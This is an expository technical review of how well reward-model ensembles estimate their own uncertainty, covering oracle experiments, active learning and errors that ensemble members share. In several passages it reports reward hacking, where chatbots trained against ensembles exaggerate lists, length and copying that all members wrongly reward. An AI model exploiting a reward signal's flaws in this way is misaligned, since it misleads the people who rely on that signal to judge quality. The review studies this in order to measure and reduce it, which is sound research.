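Uncertainty methods can rank differently on different tasks. In *probly*'s tests on ImageNet photographs, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding which predictions to withhold, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images from other datasets.

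*RewardUQ* also cites active learning, or choosing which comparisons to label, as a motivation for its score. Ignorance should matter more than label noise for this task, but the evidence is mixed. Hofman and colleagues found that a measure of ignorance consistently did best, while *probly* found that total uncertainty did at least as well as ignorance on images and better on tabular data. *probly* suggests that noisy cases often lie near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful, and that poor estimates of ignorance may also explain the result.

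### Higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data

Another common check is whether uncertainty rises on data unlike the training set. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model that reads both responses together and outputs a margin. It uses a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process), in which uncertainty grows with distance from the training data:

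u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

φ stands for the features of the comparison, Σ is smaller in directions that the training data cover well, and λ is a scaling factor. Xu and colleagues divide the margin by u. They interpret the original margin as a measure of label noise and u as a measure of ignorance.

Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference. Its average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on its training and validation data. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, with reported correlations of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench.

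The check shows that u responds to unfamiliar data, but not that u is the right size. Any positive λ puts the comparisons in the same order, so changing λ could make u much larger or smaller without affecting the result. The check doesn't relate u to the distance between the prediction and p*.

It would also miss ignorance about comparisons that look familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether its features could be used to detect that dogs were new. Cats and dogs had overlapping features, because the classifier had never needed to tell them apart. A standard distance measure scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the training classes, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model could similarly give almost the same features to a working program and one with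 a single wrong character.

Conversely, unfamiliar data can be easy. A reward model may correctly score a clear answer above gibberish on a topic absent from its training data, so high uncertainty would be wrong there. Li and colleagues point out that more training data should reduce ignorance about the labels but does not eliminate inputs from other distributions. In one of their experiments, a Bayesian classifier got worse at detecting such inputs as its training set grew. A method that measured ignorance correctly could therefore do worse on this detection test after training on more data.

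Xu and colleagues also tested whether u could pick out cases worth sending to a stronger judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1. Sending it the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench comparisons raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while sending the same number chosen at random raised it to 89.1%. This is better evidence that u reflects ignorance, since the judge could correct many of the errors. But RewardBench has too few comparisons on which people disagree for the test to show whether u stays low in those cases.

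### Error among the least uncertain half

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates uncertainty estimates by measuring the prediction error on the least uncertain half of the test responses. Its method, UARM, predicts a range for the rating that a response will receive and uses the width of that range as its uncertainty. This uncertainty can then be used to reduce the influence of unreliable rewards in training.

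UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets tested. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, UARM's mean squared error on the selected half was 0.387, compared with 0.433 for an ensemble and 0.611 for a plain model on a randomly chosen half.

Squared error includes label noise, so a method can lower it by avoiding responses on which raters disagree. Suppose a model predicts the average rating exactly for half of the responses, but individual ratings have a variance of 1. For the other half, the variance is only 0.2, but the model's prediction is off by 0.7, which adds 0.49 to the squared error. A method that keeps the responses with the least noise would select the second half and get an error of 0.69, which is better than the error of 1 it would get by correctly measuring the model's ignorance and keeping the first half.

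UARM's range is meant to contain 90% of ratings, so it has to include the variation between raters. More training data would not narrow the range for a response that raters are known to disagree about. The evaluation also uses only the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten would select the same half and leave every score unchanged.

A method can also lower the error by selecting responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. Pan and colleagues also report R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the selected ratings, so we can calculate that variance from the two figures. On UltraFeedback, it is about 3.4 for the plain model's random half but only 1.3 for the half that the ensemble selected. The ensemble's mean squared error was 68% lower than the plain model's (0.473 against 1.481), but its R² was only slightly higher (0.632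 against 0.563). Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the narrower range of ratings in the selected half.

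## How well did spread track error when the answer was known?

If an evaluator knows p* for every comparison, label noise no longer obscures whether an ensemble's spread tracks its error. Gleave and Irving (2022) met this condition by replacing human annotators with a model whose label probabilities they knew. They appear to be the first to show directly that an ensemble of language reward models can be well calibrated while its spread is a poor guide to its errors.

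### Calibrated models of summary preferences

The data were human comparisons of machine-written summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The Reddit comparisons were split into 92,858 for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons of news summaries served as a test on unfamiliar text. The reward models started from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

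After training on the full dataset, the three model sizes matched 61%, 62% and 65% of the Reddit test labels, similar to the accuracy of earlier reward models for this data. In Gleave and Irving's reliability diagrams, the points lay close to the diagonal and were closer with larger models and training sets.

A calibrated model that is right 62% of the time gives its favoured summary an average probability of about 0.62. These models' low confidence on most comparisons was therefore consistent with their accuracy.

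### Letting the ensemble choose its training data

If an ensemble's spread measures ignorance, it should help identify the comparisons most worth labelling. Gleave and Irving tested two rules that used the ensemble in their active-learning experiment with the 417-million-parameter model, where choosing comparisons with probabilities near 0.5 did not help. From each set of 16 candidates, one rule chose the comparison on which the members' probabilities had the largest variance. The other, a form of Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward.

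They ran every rule with five random seeds. None was significantly more accurate than random choice on the Reddit or news test sets, after 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

The test could easily have missed a small benefit. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the same model reached only 62% with all 92,858 comparisons, so even a very good rule had little room to improve on choosing comparisons at random. The 62% figure, also based on five seeds, had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus three points. Gleave and Irving add that choosing from an existing dataset may understate the benefit, because an algorithm that could create new pairs of summaries might produce more informative ones.

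They considered three explanations for the result. The spread might be a poor measure of ignorance, the rules might use a good spread badly, or all the comparisons might be about equally informative. They needed a dataset with known p* to test the first explanation.

### The oracle experiment

Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and called it the oracle. They replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. If the oracle gave summary A a probability of 0.8, the new label favoured A with probability 0.8. In this artificial dataset p* is the oracle's probability, so the label noise is known exactly. In the example above, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

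They trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data and compared the ensembles' predictions with the oracle's. Suppose four members give this comparison probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.7, so the error is 0.1, and the variance is 0.005.

As the measure of error, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For a prediction p close to the oracle's probability q, it is roughly

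(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)),

or about 0.03 in the example. They then ranked the comparisons twice, once by variance and once by divergence, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). It is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation between spread and error was about 0.25 for ensembles of 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. It rose modestly with model size. Training each member on a random half of the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

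Gleave and Irving conclude that the poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why active learning failed. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

### How weak is a correlation of 0.36?

Squaring the correlation of 0.36 gives 0.13, which Gleave and Irving describe as the share of the variance in model error that the spread explains. Strictly, it is the share of the variance in the ranks of the errors. If the ranks of spread and error are related as they would be for two normally distributed quantities, then of two comparisons, the one with more spread has the larger error 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and 58% of the time at 0.25, compared with 50% for guessing.

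But even a perfect spread would not reach a correlation of 1, because a standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, and any single error can be much smaller or larger by chance. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 for half of the comparisons and 0.10 for the other half, and an ensemble's spread matches both figures. An error from the second half is larger than one from the first half only 70% of the time, and the rank correlation between spread and error size is 0.35. If the standard deviations differed by a factor of ten, the correlation would be 0.76.

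The best result in the oracle experiment therefore roughly matches what a perfect spread would achieve if ignorance varied by a factor of two. We can't tell how good or bad the spread was without knowing how much the ensemble's true ignorance varied across comparisons.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, prove a similar limit for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between reported variance and squared error. They assume that the squared error equals V × Z², where V is the reported variance and Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The correlation then cannot exceed 1/√3, or 0.577. Under the same assumption, its exact value is

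1 / √(3 + 2/c²),

where c is the standard deviation of V divided by its mean. The 3 is the average of Z⁴. The correlation is 0.45 if c is 1 and only 0.30 if c is 0.5, although the variance is correct for every prediction in both cases.

Measuring error as a divergence also affects how well spread can track it. A small gap between p and q produces a divergence nearly three times as large at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.5, because the divergence is inversely proportional to q(1 − q) when the gap is small. The variance of the members' probabilities isn't weighted this way, so an ensemble could estimate its squared error perfectly and still rank the divergences imperfectly.

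A rank correlation doesn't show whether the spread is the right size, and neither do the benchmark scores that use only the order of the uncertainties. With an oracle, an evaluator can check the size by grouping comparisons with similar reported variance and comparing that variance with the group's average squared error. Gleave and Irving reported a rank correlation instead, so their result doesn't show whether the spread was too narrow or too wide overall.

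### Would a larger ensemble do better?

The correlation rose with the number of members, so Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. But part of the rise probably came from measuring the variance more precisely. If the members' outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from three members is as large as the variance. It falls to 22% of the variance with 42 members and about 4% with 1,000. Most of this noise is already gone at 42 members, so adding more would help little if the members all make similar mistakes.

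### The oracle is also a reward model

The oracle is a neural network trained on the same kind of comparisons, so its preferences depend on features that such a network can learn. People may prefer a summary for a reason that neither the oracle nor any ensemble member can detect, such as whether a claim in it is true. The ensemble members may then agree on the wrong answer. The experiment contains no such errors, because the oracle's preferences count as the truth. The correlation between spread and error about human preferences could therefore be lower than 0.36.

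The oracle's labels may also be noisier than people's, because the oracle has grouping loss of its own. It might assign 0.7 to a comparison with a human p* of 0.95, which would raise the label noise from 0.05 to 0.21. The experiment shows how well the spread tracked error relative to the oracle's probabilities. Collecting repeated human labels would show how well it tracks error relative to people's.

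If an ensemble is trained on human labels and a stronger model is used only as the reference for measuring error, the reference adds its own mistakes to the measurement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that independent noise in such a reference appears as an error shared by all the models under test. Suppose the truth is 0.7, three members predict 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reference wrongly gives 0.8. The members' mean is correct but appears 0.1 too low. Their disagreement cannot reveal this apparent error, because the mistake is in the reference. Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by drawing the training labels from the oracle itself.

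### Does the result hold for other tasks?

Gleave and Irving acknowledge that they tested only one narrow task, judging summaries, and that the results might differ for open-ended conversation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, hypothesise that the weak correlation came from the summarisation task, and that more open-ended questions would produce more error from ignorance. They built an ensemble of three output heads on one language model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions.

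This is plausible, since a wider range of questions could make ignorance vary more, which raises the correlation that a good spread can reach. But Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure that correlation. They plotted the calibration of probabilities computed from the mean, minimum and other summaries of the heads' rewards, which tests the predictions rather than the spread. The probabilities from the minimum were miscalibrated, but at high confidence they were right more often than predicted, and Ahmed and colleagues took this as a sign of useful caution.

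They also describe the data inconsistently. They call the questions more open-ended than summarisation when they discuss calibration, but elsewhere say the dataset emphasises closed questions, usually with a well-defined answer. And they attribute the earlier result to an ensemble with separate heads on a shared model, whereas Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a complete copy of the model for each member. Their objection is therefore still a hypothesis about which tasks would give a better result.

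No published study appears to have repeated the oracle test with larger reward models. The closest later experiments either measured something else or did not involve human preferences.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on preferences generated by a 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the two models' disagreement about a response and the larger model's score for it was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses generated to make the two models disagree.

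These figures relate disagreement to quality rather than error. If two models agree that a bad response is bad, quality is low but there is no disagreement or error. The stronger correlation may also reflect how the researchers produced the responses. They looked for text that the first model scored highly and the second scored poorly, so disagreement was high when the second model's score was low. A correlation with the larger model's score would then mainly show that the second model agreed with the larger one.

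Menet and colleagues did compare variance with error when designing drug molecules. Their ensemble consists of 16 versions of a language model that generates molecules, and each version has its own small set of weights in the last layer. The more probable a version makes a molecule relative to the original model, the higher the reward it implies for that molecule. Since these rewards have an arbitrary zero point, the researchers measured each one relative to a group average. They then compared the ensemble's predictions with scores from the software that defines the task.

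The correlations between variance and squared error were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 on three design tasks. Menet and colleagues call this nearly optimal, given the limit of 0.577. These correlations are good evidence that the variance of an ensemble that shares most of its weights can indicate where its errors are large. But they don't establish that the variances were the right size.

The molecule figures also can't be compared directly with 0.36, because they are Pearson correlations with squared error, while Gleave and Irving used ranks and divergences. The learning problem was easier in one respect, because the software gave each molecule a numerical score without noise, whereas a reward model trained on preferences gets one noisy choice per comparison.

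### Active learning as indirect evidence

If spread identifies useful comparisons, active learning should beat random choice, and in several later experiments it did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023), which Irving co-wrote, responds directly to the earlier negative result. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Their main method adds an epinet, a small network with a random input, and measures spread by how much the output changes with that input.

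On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, choosing training examples with the epinet matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset while using half as many labels. Ensembles and dropout also did better than random choice. So an ensemble's spread can be useful even when its members are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. But rules based only on the predicted probabilities also worked on these tasks, though they hadn't on the summaries. This may be because label noise varies less in GLUE, which would make total uncertainty a better stand-in for ignorance.

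In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) simulated annotators' preferences with a reward model based on Gemini Pro, drawing each choice from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. A smaller reward model based on Gemini Nano learned from these choices. For each prompt, it picked two of 100 candidate responses to compare. The researchers measured how often the simulator preferred the responses that the trained model ranked highest.

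The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one plausible reward function from the model's uncertainty and picks the response that function ranks highest, then repeats with new draws until it has two different responses. It needed far fewer comparisons than choosing responses at random or using a single reward model without uncertainty estimates. Choosing the pair with the largest variance in preference probability did worse with the same kind of uncertainty estimate. That rule is close to one of those that failed on the summaries.

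Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule wastes labels on responses already known to be poor. A comparison between two bad responses may have high variance if their rewards are uncertain, but labelling it doesn't help to find the best response. The failure of active learning is therefore weaker evidence that the spread was bad. Gleave and Irving thought the choice of rule was unlikely to explain their result, because a similar variance rule had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in the 2017 film-clip study. Their oracle experiment is better evidence, because it measures the relation between spread and error without any selection rule.

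Some active-learning results are weak evidence about spread because the selection rules depend on other quantities. Melikidze and colleagues report comparable or better chatbots with as little as one sixth of the annotated data, but their two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The gain may come from favouring those pairs and not from the uncertainty estimates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that active selection had almost no benefit over random choice when training chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences. Its method selected prompts where the chatbot's responses varied most, then pairs with the largest reward margins. Neither step used an ensemble, so the negative result isn't evidence against ensemble spread.

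### Calibration and active learning in the same experiment

Zhou and Biyik report calibration and active learning results for the same five methods, so we can check whether better calibration goes with better active learning. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal distribution over 200 directions in which the network's weights can vary, and updates it after each label. They compared it with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, and two approximate Bayesian methods. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples the last layer's weights.

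The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They learned from 8 initial labels and 60 more on each of 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking. For each label, a simulated annotator chose between two stretches of behaviour, and 5% to 15% of its choices were wrong. Each method ran once with random comparisons and once with comparisons chosen for the highest mutual information between the label and the choice of network. The table gives the difference in average log-likelihood on test comparisons over the course of learning.

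| Method | Gain from active choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but did not reliably gain from active learning, in which a model chooses its own comparisons. The ensemble gained the most. Low ECE therefore did not predict a benefit from active learning. But the ECE results come from only one of the tasks, and confident predictions may have lowered the ECE because the test pairs were in a fixed order.

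The gains can't be used to rank the methods' spreads either, because some methods had more room to improve than others. PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used active choice. Combined with the table, this means it was already about 0.16 ahead when both used random choice, so it had less left to gain even if its estimates of ignorance were just as good.

The selection rule mattered here too. When Zhou and Biyik chose comparisons by how much the sampled networks disagreed about which option would win, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC did better than with random choice. This rule considers only which option each network favors, so it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 as complete disagreement, while mutual information treats them as nearly identical.

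When crowdsourced human annotators replaced the simulated one, active choice did not improve any of the five methods, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators' preferences differed too much for methods designed to learn from one person. Poor estimates of ignorance could also explain this result. The true preference probabilities would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers knew them only for the simulated annotator.

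## Why do ensemble members agree when they are wrong?

An ensemble's spread can only reveal mistakes on which its members differ, so it misses any error they all share. Gleave and Irving suspected that a common pretrained model caused the weak correlation of 0.36 that they found, but pretraining is only one source of shared error.

### Where shared error comes from

A pretrained language model's features affect which differences between responses a reward model built on it can easily learn. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that reward models also inherit values from the language model. The researchers scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then used psycholinguistic tools to measure which values the high-scoring words expressed. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, differed systematically.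 The same differences appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to words, and they persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. These comparisons don't show which family is wrong, but five reward models built on the same Llama model would probably all inherit its biases.

Members usually also train on the same labels, so they share the same sampling error. Suppose p* is 0.7 for some type of comparison, but 9 of the 10 training labels happen to favour A. Every member that fits these labels will predict about 0.9. Resampling the data for each member would spread the predictions around 0.9, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 0.095, but it wouldn't move their average towards 0.7.

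Annotators' habits are harder to classify. If people in general prefer longer answers, p* includes that preference, and a model that learns it predicts p* correctly even if longer answers are no better. But if only the annotators who labelled the training data have this habit, every member learns a preference that the wider population lacks. Resampling those annotators' labels can't reveal the problem.

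Ensemble members that share an architecture can all lack the same information. If the design cuts off long responses, for example, a mistake in the last paragraph is missing from every member's input.

The form of the model can also be wrong. Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A, which is possible even if each person has a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this cycle because it gives each response a single reward. Its best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair. Well-trained members would all make this same prediction, whatever their random seeds and however much data they had.

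### Variance between runs and bias common to all runs

To separate these errors, imagine that a developer repeats the whole training procedure many times, each time with a new dataset and a new random seed. For one comparison, let p be the prediction of a single run and μ the mean prediction over all runs. By the identity for bias and variance used earlier,

average of (p − p*)² = (μ − p*)² + average of (p − μ)².

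The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance between runs. If p* is 0.9 and the runs predict 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is only 0.0017. More runs would estimate the variance more precisely but would not reveal the bias.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use this decomposition to argue that common estimates of ignorance are "fundamentally incomplete". The estimates omit the bias, and they also include only part of the variance. Members of a typical ensemble differ in their random seeds but train on one dataset, so their disagreement doesn't show how a different dataset would have changed the predictions. If V_seed is the variance between seeds and V_data is the variance that new datasets would add, an ensemble of J members has

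expected squared error of the mean = bias² + V_data + V_seed / J

expected variance of the members = V_seed × (J − 1) / J.

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that disagreement can show.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate both omissions on an artificial curve whose left side is hard to learn but has almost noiseless data, while its right side is simple but has noisy data. Their networks predict both the height of the curve and the amount of noise. On the left, an ensemble of ten networks missed the true curve, but its members' predictions agreed closely and their noise estimates included the error. The networks were flexible enough to represent the curve, but their predictions were biased by regularisation, the restrictions that developers place on training to stop a network from memorising its data.

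To measure the full variance, the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's spread underestimated this variance, as did the other methods they tested, including ensembles with resampled data. The researchers recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on ignorance and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

The finding that bias inflates the noise estimate doesn't carry over directly to preference models. A network with a separate noise output includes its own squared errors in the noise estimate, which can only raise it. In a preference model, the noise estimate is p(1 − p), so bias can raise or lower it. If p* is 0.9 and every member gives 0.6, the estimated noise is 0.24 and the true noise is 0.09. If p* is 0.6 and every member gives 0.9, the estimated noise is 0.09 and the true noise is 0.24. The spread is zero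 in both cases, although the prediction is off by 0.3.

Hoarau relates this argument to epistemic calibration, which requires the label frequency to match the mean prediction for each reported distribution. Hoarau concludes that the spread of a model that meets this criterion cannot encode bias. This is true of the direction of an error, but the spread can still encode its size. Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 0.7 on two groups of comparisons. In the first group, p* is always 0.7 and the members agree. In the second, p* is 1 for half of the comparisons and 0.4 for the rest, and on every comparison half of the members predict 1 and the other half predict 0.4. The label frequency is 0.7 in both groups, so the ensemble meets the criterion, and its spread correctly shows that the mean is far from p* in the second group.

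The two papers also define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues measure the distance from p* for each input, while Hoarau averages over all inputs with the same predictions. Hoarau therefore sees the results as complementary.

### How disagreement relates to the error of the mean

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab give a formula for the effect of shared error. They study J judges, which can be reward models or language models that score responses. Each judge's reward for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Across the candidate responses to a given prompt, each judge's errors have mean zero and variance σ². The average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ.

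The sum of the J errors has variance Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ², because there are J variances and J(J − 1) covariances. Dividing by J² gives the error variance of the mean:

σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The expected disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' rewards and their mean. If the judges have the same offset on each prompt, it equals

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

By the same identity as before, the two quantities always add up to σ². For five judges with σ² = 1, the formulas give:

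| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ensemble with ρ = 0.8 looks far more certain than the one with ρ = 0.1, but its mean has three times the error variance. A developer who used the disagreement to estimate the mean's squared error would get a value about five times too small at ρ = 0.8 and 2.6 times too large at ρ = 0.1. The estimate would be right only at ρ = (J − 2) / (2(J − 1)), which is 0.375 for five judges and approaches 0.5 for very large ensembles.

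Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps when their errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of ρ = 0.8, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 0.84 of a single judge's, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.80. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of judges, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the actual number. Five judges at this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges.

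The formulas describe averages over many responses. They don't rule out that, within one ensemble, the responses with more disagreement also have larger errors.

Afrin and Shihab call their judges "calibrated", but they mean only that the rewards are on a common scale, which they achieve by subtracting a constant from each judge's scores and dividing by another. Judges calibrated this way can still have preference probabilities that don't match label frequencies. Rescaling also doesn't remove the prompt-specific offsets described earlier, which can add to the disagreement.

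### Why the judges' rewards cannot reveal shared error

To apply the formulas, an evaluator needs to know ρ. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' rewards aren't enough to determine the shared error behind it. Write judge j's reward for response a as

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a),

where q is the true quality, b_j is the judge's offset for this prompt and e_j is its error. Now choose any function h(a) that averages zero over the candidate responses. Replace the quality q with q + h and every error e_j with e_j − h. The two changes cancel, so every reward is the same as before, and the new errors still average zero. The disagreement is the same too. But the mean error has changed by −h. No calculation on the rewards can tell the two cases apart, because the rewards are identical.

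For example, suppose every judge gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of −1. If these are the true qualities, all the errors are zero. If the true qualities are instead −1 for A and 1 for B, every judge overrates A by 2 and underrates B by 2. The judges agree perfectly in both cases.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of judges or responses. An evaluator can get around it by measuring quality from outside the ensemble or by assuming a particular statistical structure for the judges' errors.

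### How much error do real ensembles share?

Afrin and Shihab estimated the overlap for real reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.55. They also cite a study by Guneet Kohli (2026), in which nine leading language models from seven families provided only about two independent votes. Using different families therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

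The figure of 1.5 probably understates the judges' independence, because the stand-in's mistakes look like error that all the judges share. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, a stand-in with an error variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Measuring the errors against each of two stand-ins and taking the covariance brought the estimate back to 0.62, but this works only if the stand-ins make independent mistakes. Good stand-ins may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

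Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using five random seeds per size to vary the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members were each pretrained separately and one whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

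The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones matched 71.4% of the human labels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more when each picked the best of 64 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining.

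The rewards for these picks show how much error the models shared. A model gave its own picks an average reward of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Measured against 2.35, the model overrated its picks by 0.53, and models with the same pretraining repeated 0.28 of that, or about half. For the two smaller sizes, the share was just over 70%. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss a large part of this error. The true share is probably higher, because models with different pretraining also make some of the same mistakes.

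Separate pretraining also led to better choices. The researchers used each ensemble's mean reward to pick the best of several chatbot responses. A larger reward model then compared these picks with ordinary responses from the same chatbot. The table shows how often it preferred the picks.

| Reward model used to pick | Summaries (best of 64) | Helpful answers (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
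| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. When PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged the outputs, the advantage of separate pretraining remained for summaries but was not significant for helpful answers.

Even separately pretrained members had failures in common. Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots to maximise the ensemble's reward and found that the chatbots exaggerated features that all the members rewarded:

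- About half of the helpful answers ended up as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual consistency, perhaps because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

In the preference data, the preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the reward models appear to have extended this weak pattern to lengths well beyond the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's spread is informative near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the data its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The reward models did disagree more as the chatbots trained, so their spread reflected some of the change,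 but not these habits.

### Making the members differ

Of the remedies, pretraining each member separately has the best direct evidence, but it takes a lot of compute and, as these failures show, does not fully solve the problem. A method that needs less compute is to give each member a prior function, which is a fixed, randomly initialised network whose output is added to the trainable network's output. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the labels, so the random differences between members shrink where data are plentiful and remain where they are scarce.

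Different starting weights may not be enough to make ensemble members disagree, as Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues explain in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022). If the loss has a single lowest point, as in regularised linear regression, every member ends up there and they all make the same predictions. This would also happen to linear reward heads on a frozen language model if they were trained with cross-entropy and a standard penalty on large weights. Pulling each head towards its own random starting point, as *RewardUQ* does, avoids this and has much the same effect as a prior function.

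Dwaracherla and colleagues tested ensembles on artificial classification problems. Ensembles with and without prior functions predicted single labels about equally well, and no better than one network. Those with prior functions were clearly better at predicting ten labels jointly, which also depends on how uncertainty about one input relates to uncertainty about another. Resampling the data helped further when label noise varied between inputs.

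The developer chooses the scale of the random networks, which partly determines how ignorant the ensemble appears. Suppose the random networks' margins have a standard deviation of 3 on an unfamiliar type of comparison, and training leaves them unchanged. The ensemble's margins will then have a standard deviation of 3, even if true margins on such comparisons rarely exceed 0.5. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried several scales on a set of photographs and used the best one for each problem.

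Prior functions also can't recover information that the pretrained model has discarded. If the random networks take a frozen model's features as input, each member gives equal rewards to two responses with the same features, however different the members are.

Other researchers add a loss term that rewards diversity. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA adapters gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the adapters were too similar. They stacked the adapters' matrices into one matrix and trained for a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. This ratio is high when the adapters use different directions in weight space.

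The ECE barely changed, from 0.480 to 0.481 for a small model and from 0.496 to 0.485 for Llama2-7B. The ECE ignores the spread, so this isn't evidence against the method. When Zhai and colleagues trained a chatbot against each ensemble, the ordinary ensemble's spread rose steeply early on, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of an overtrained chatbot. The diverse ensemble's spread rose more gradually, but the researchers didn't check whether it matched the size of the errors. Training on the diverse ensemble's mean reward still eventually lowered quality, as judged by a larger reward model, so some shared error remained.

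### When extra diversity overstates ignorance

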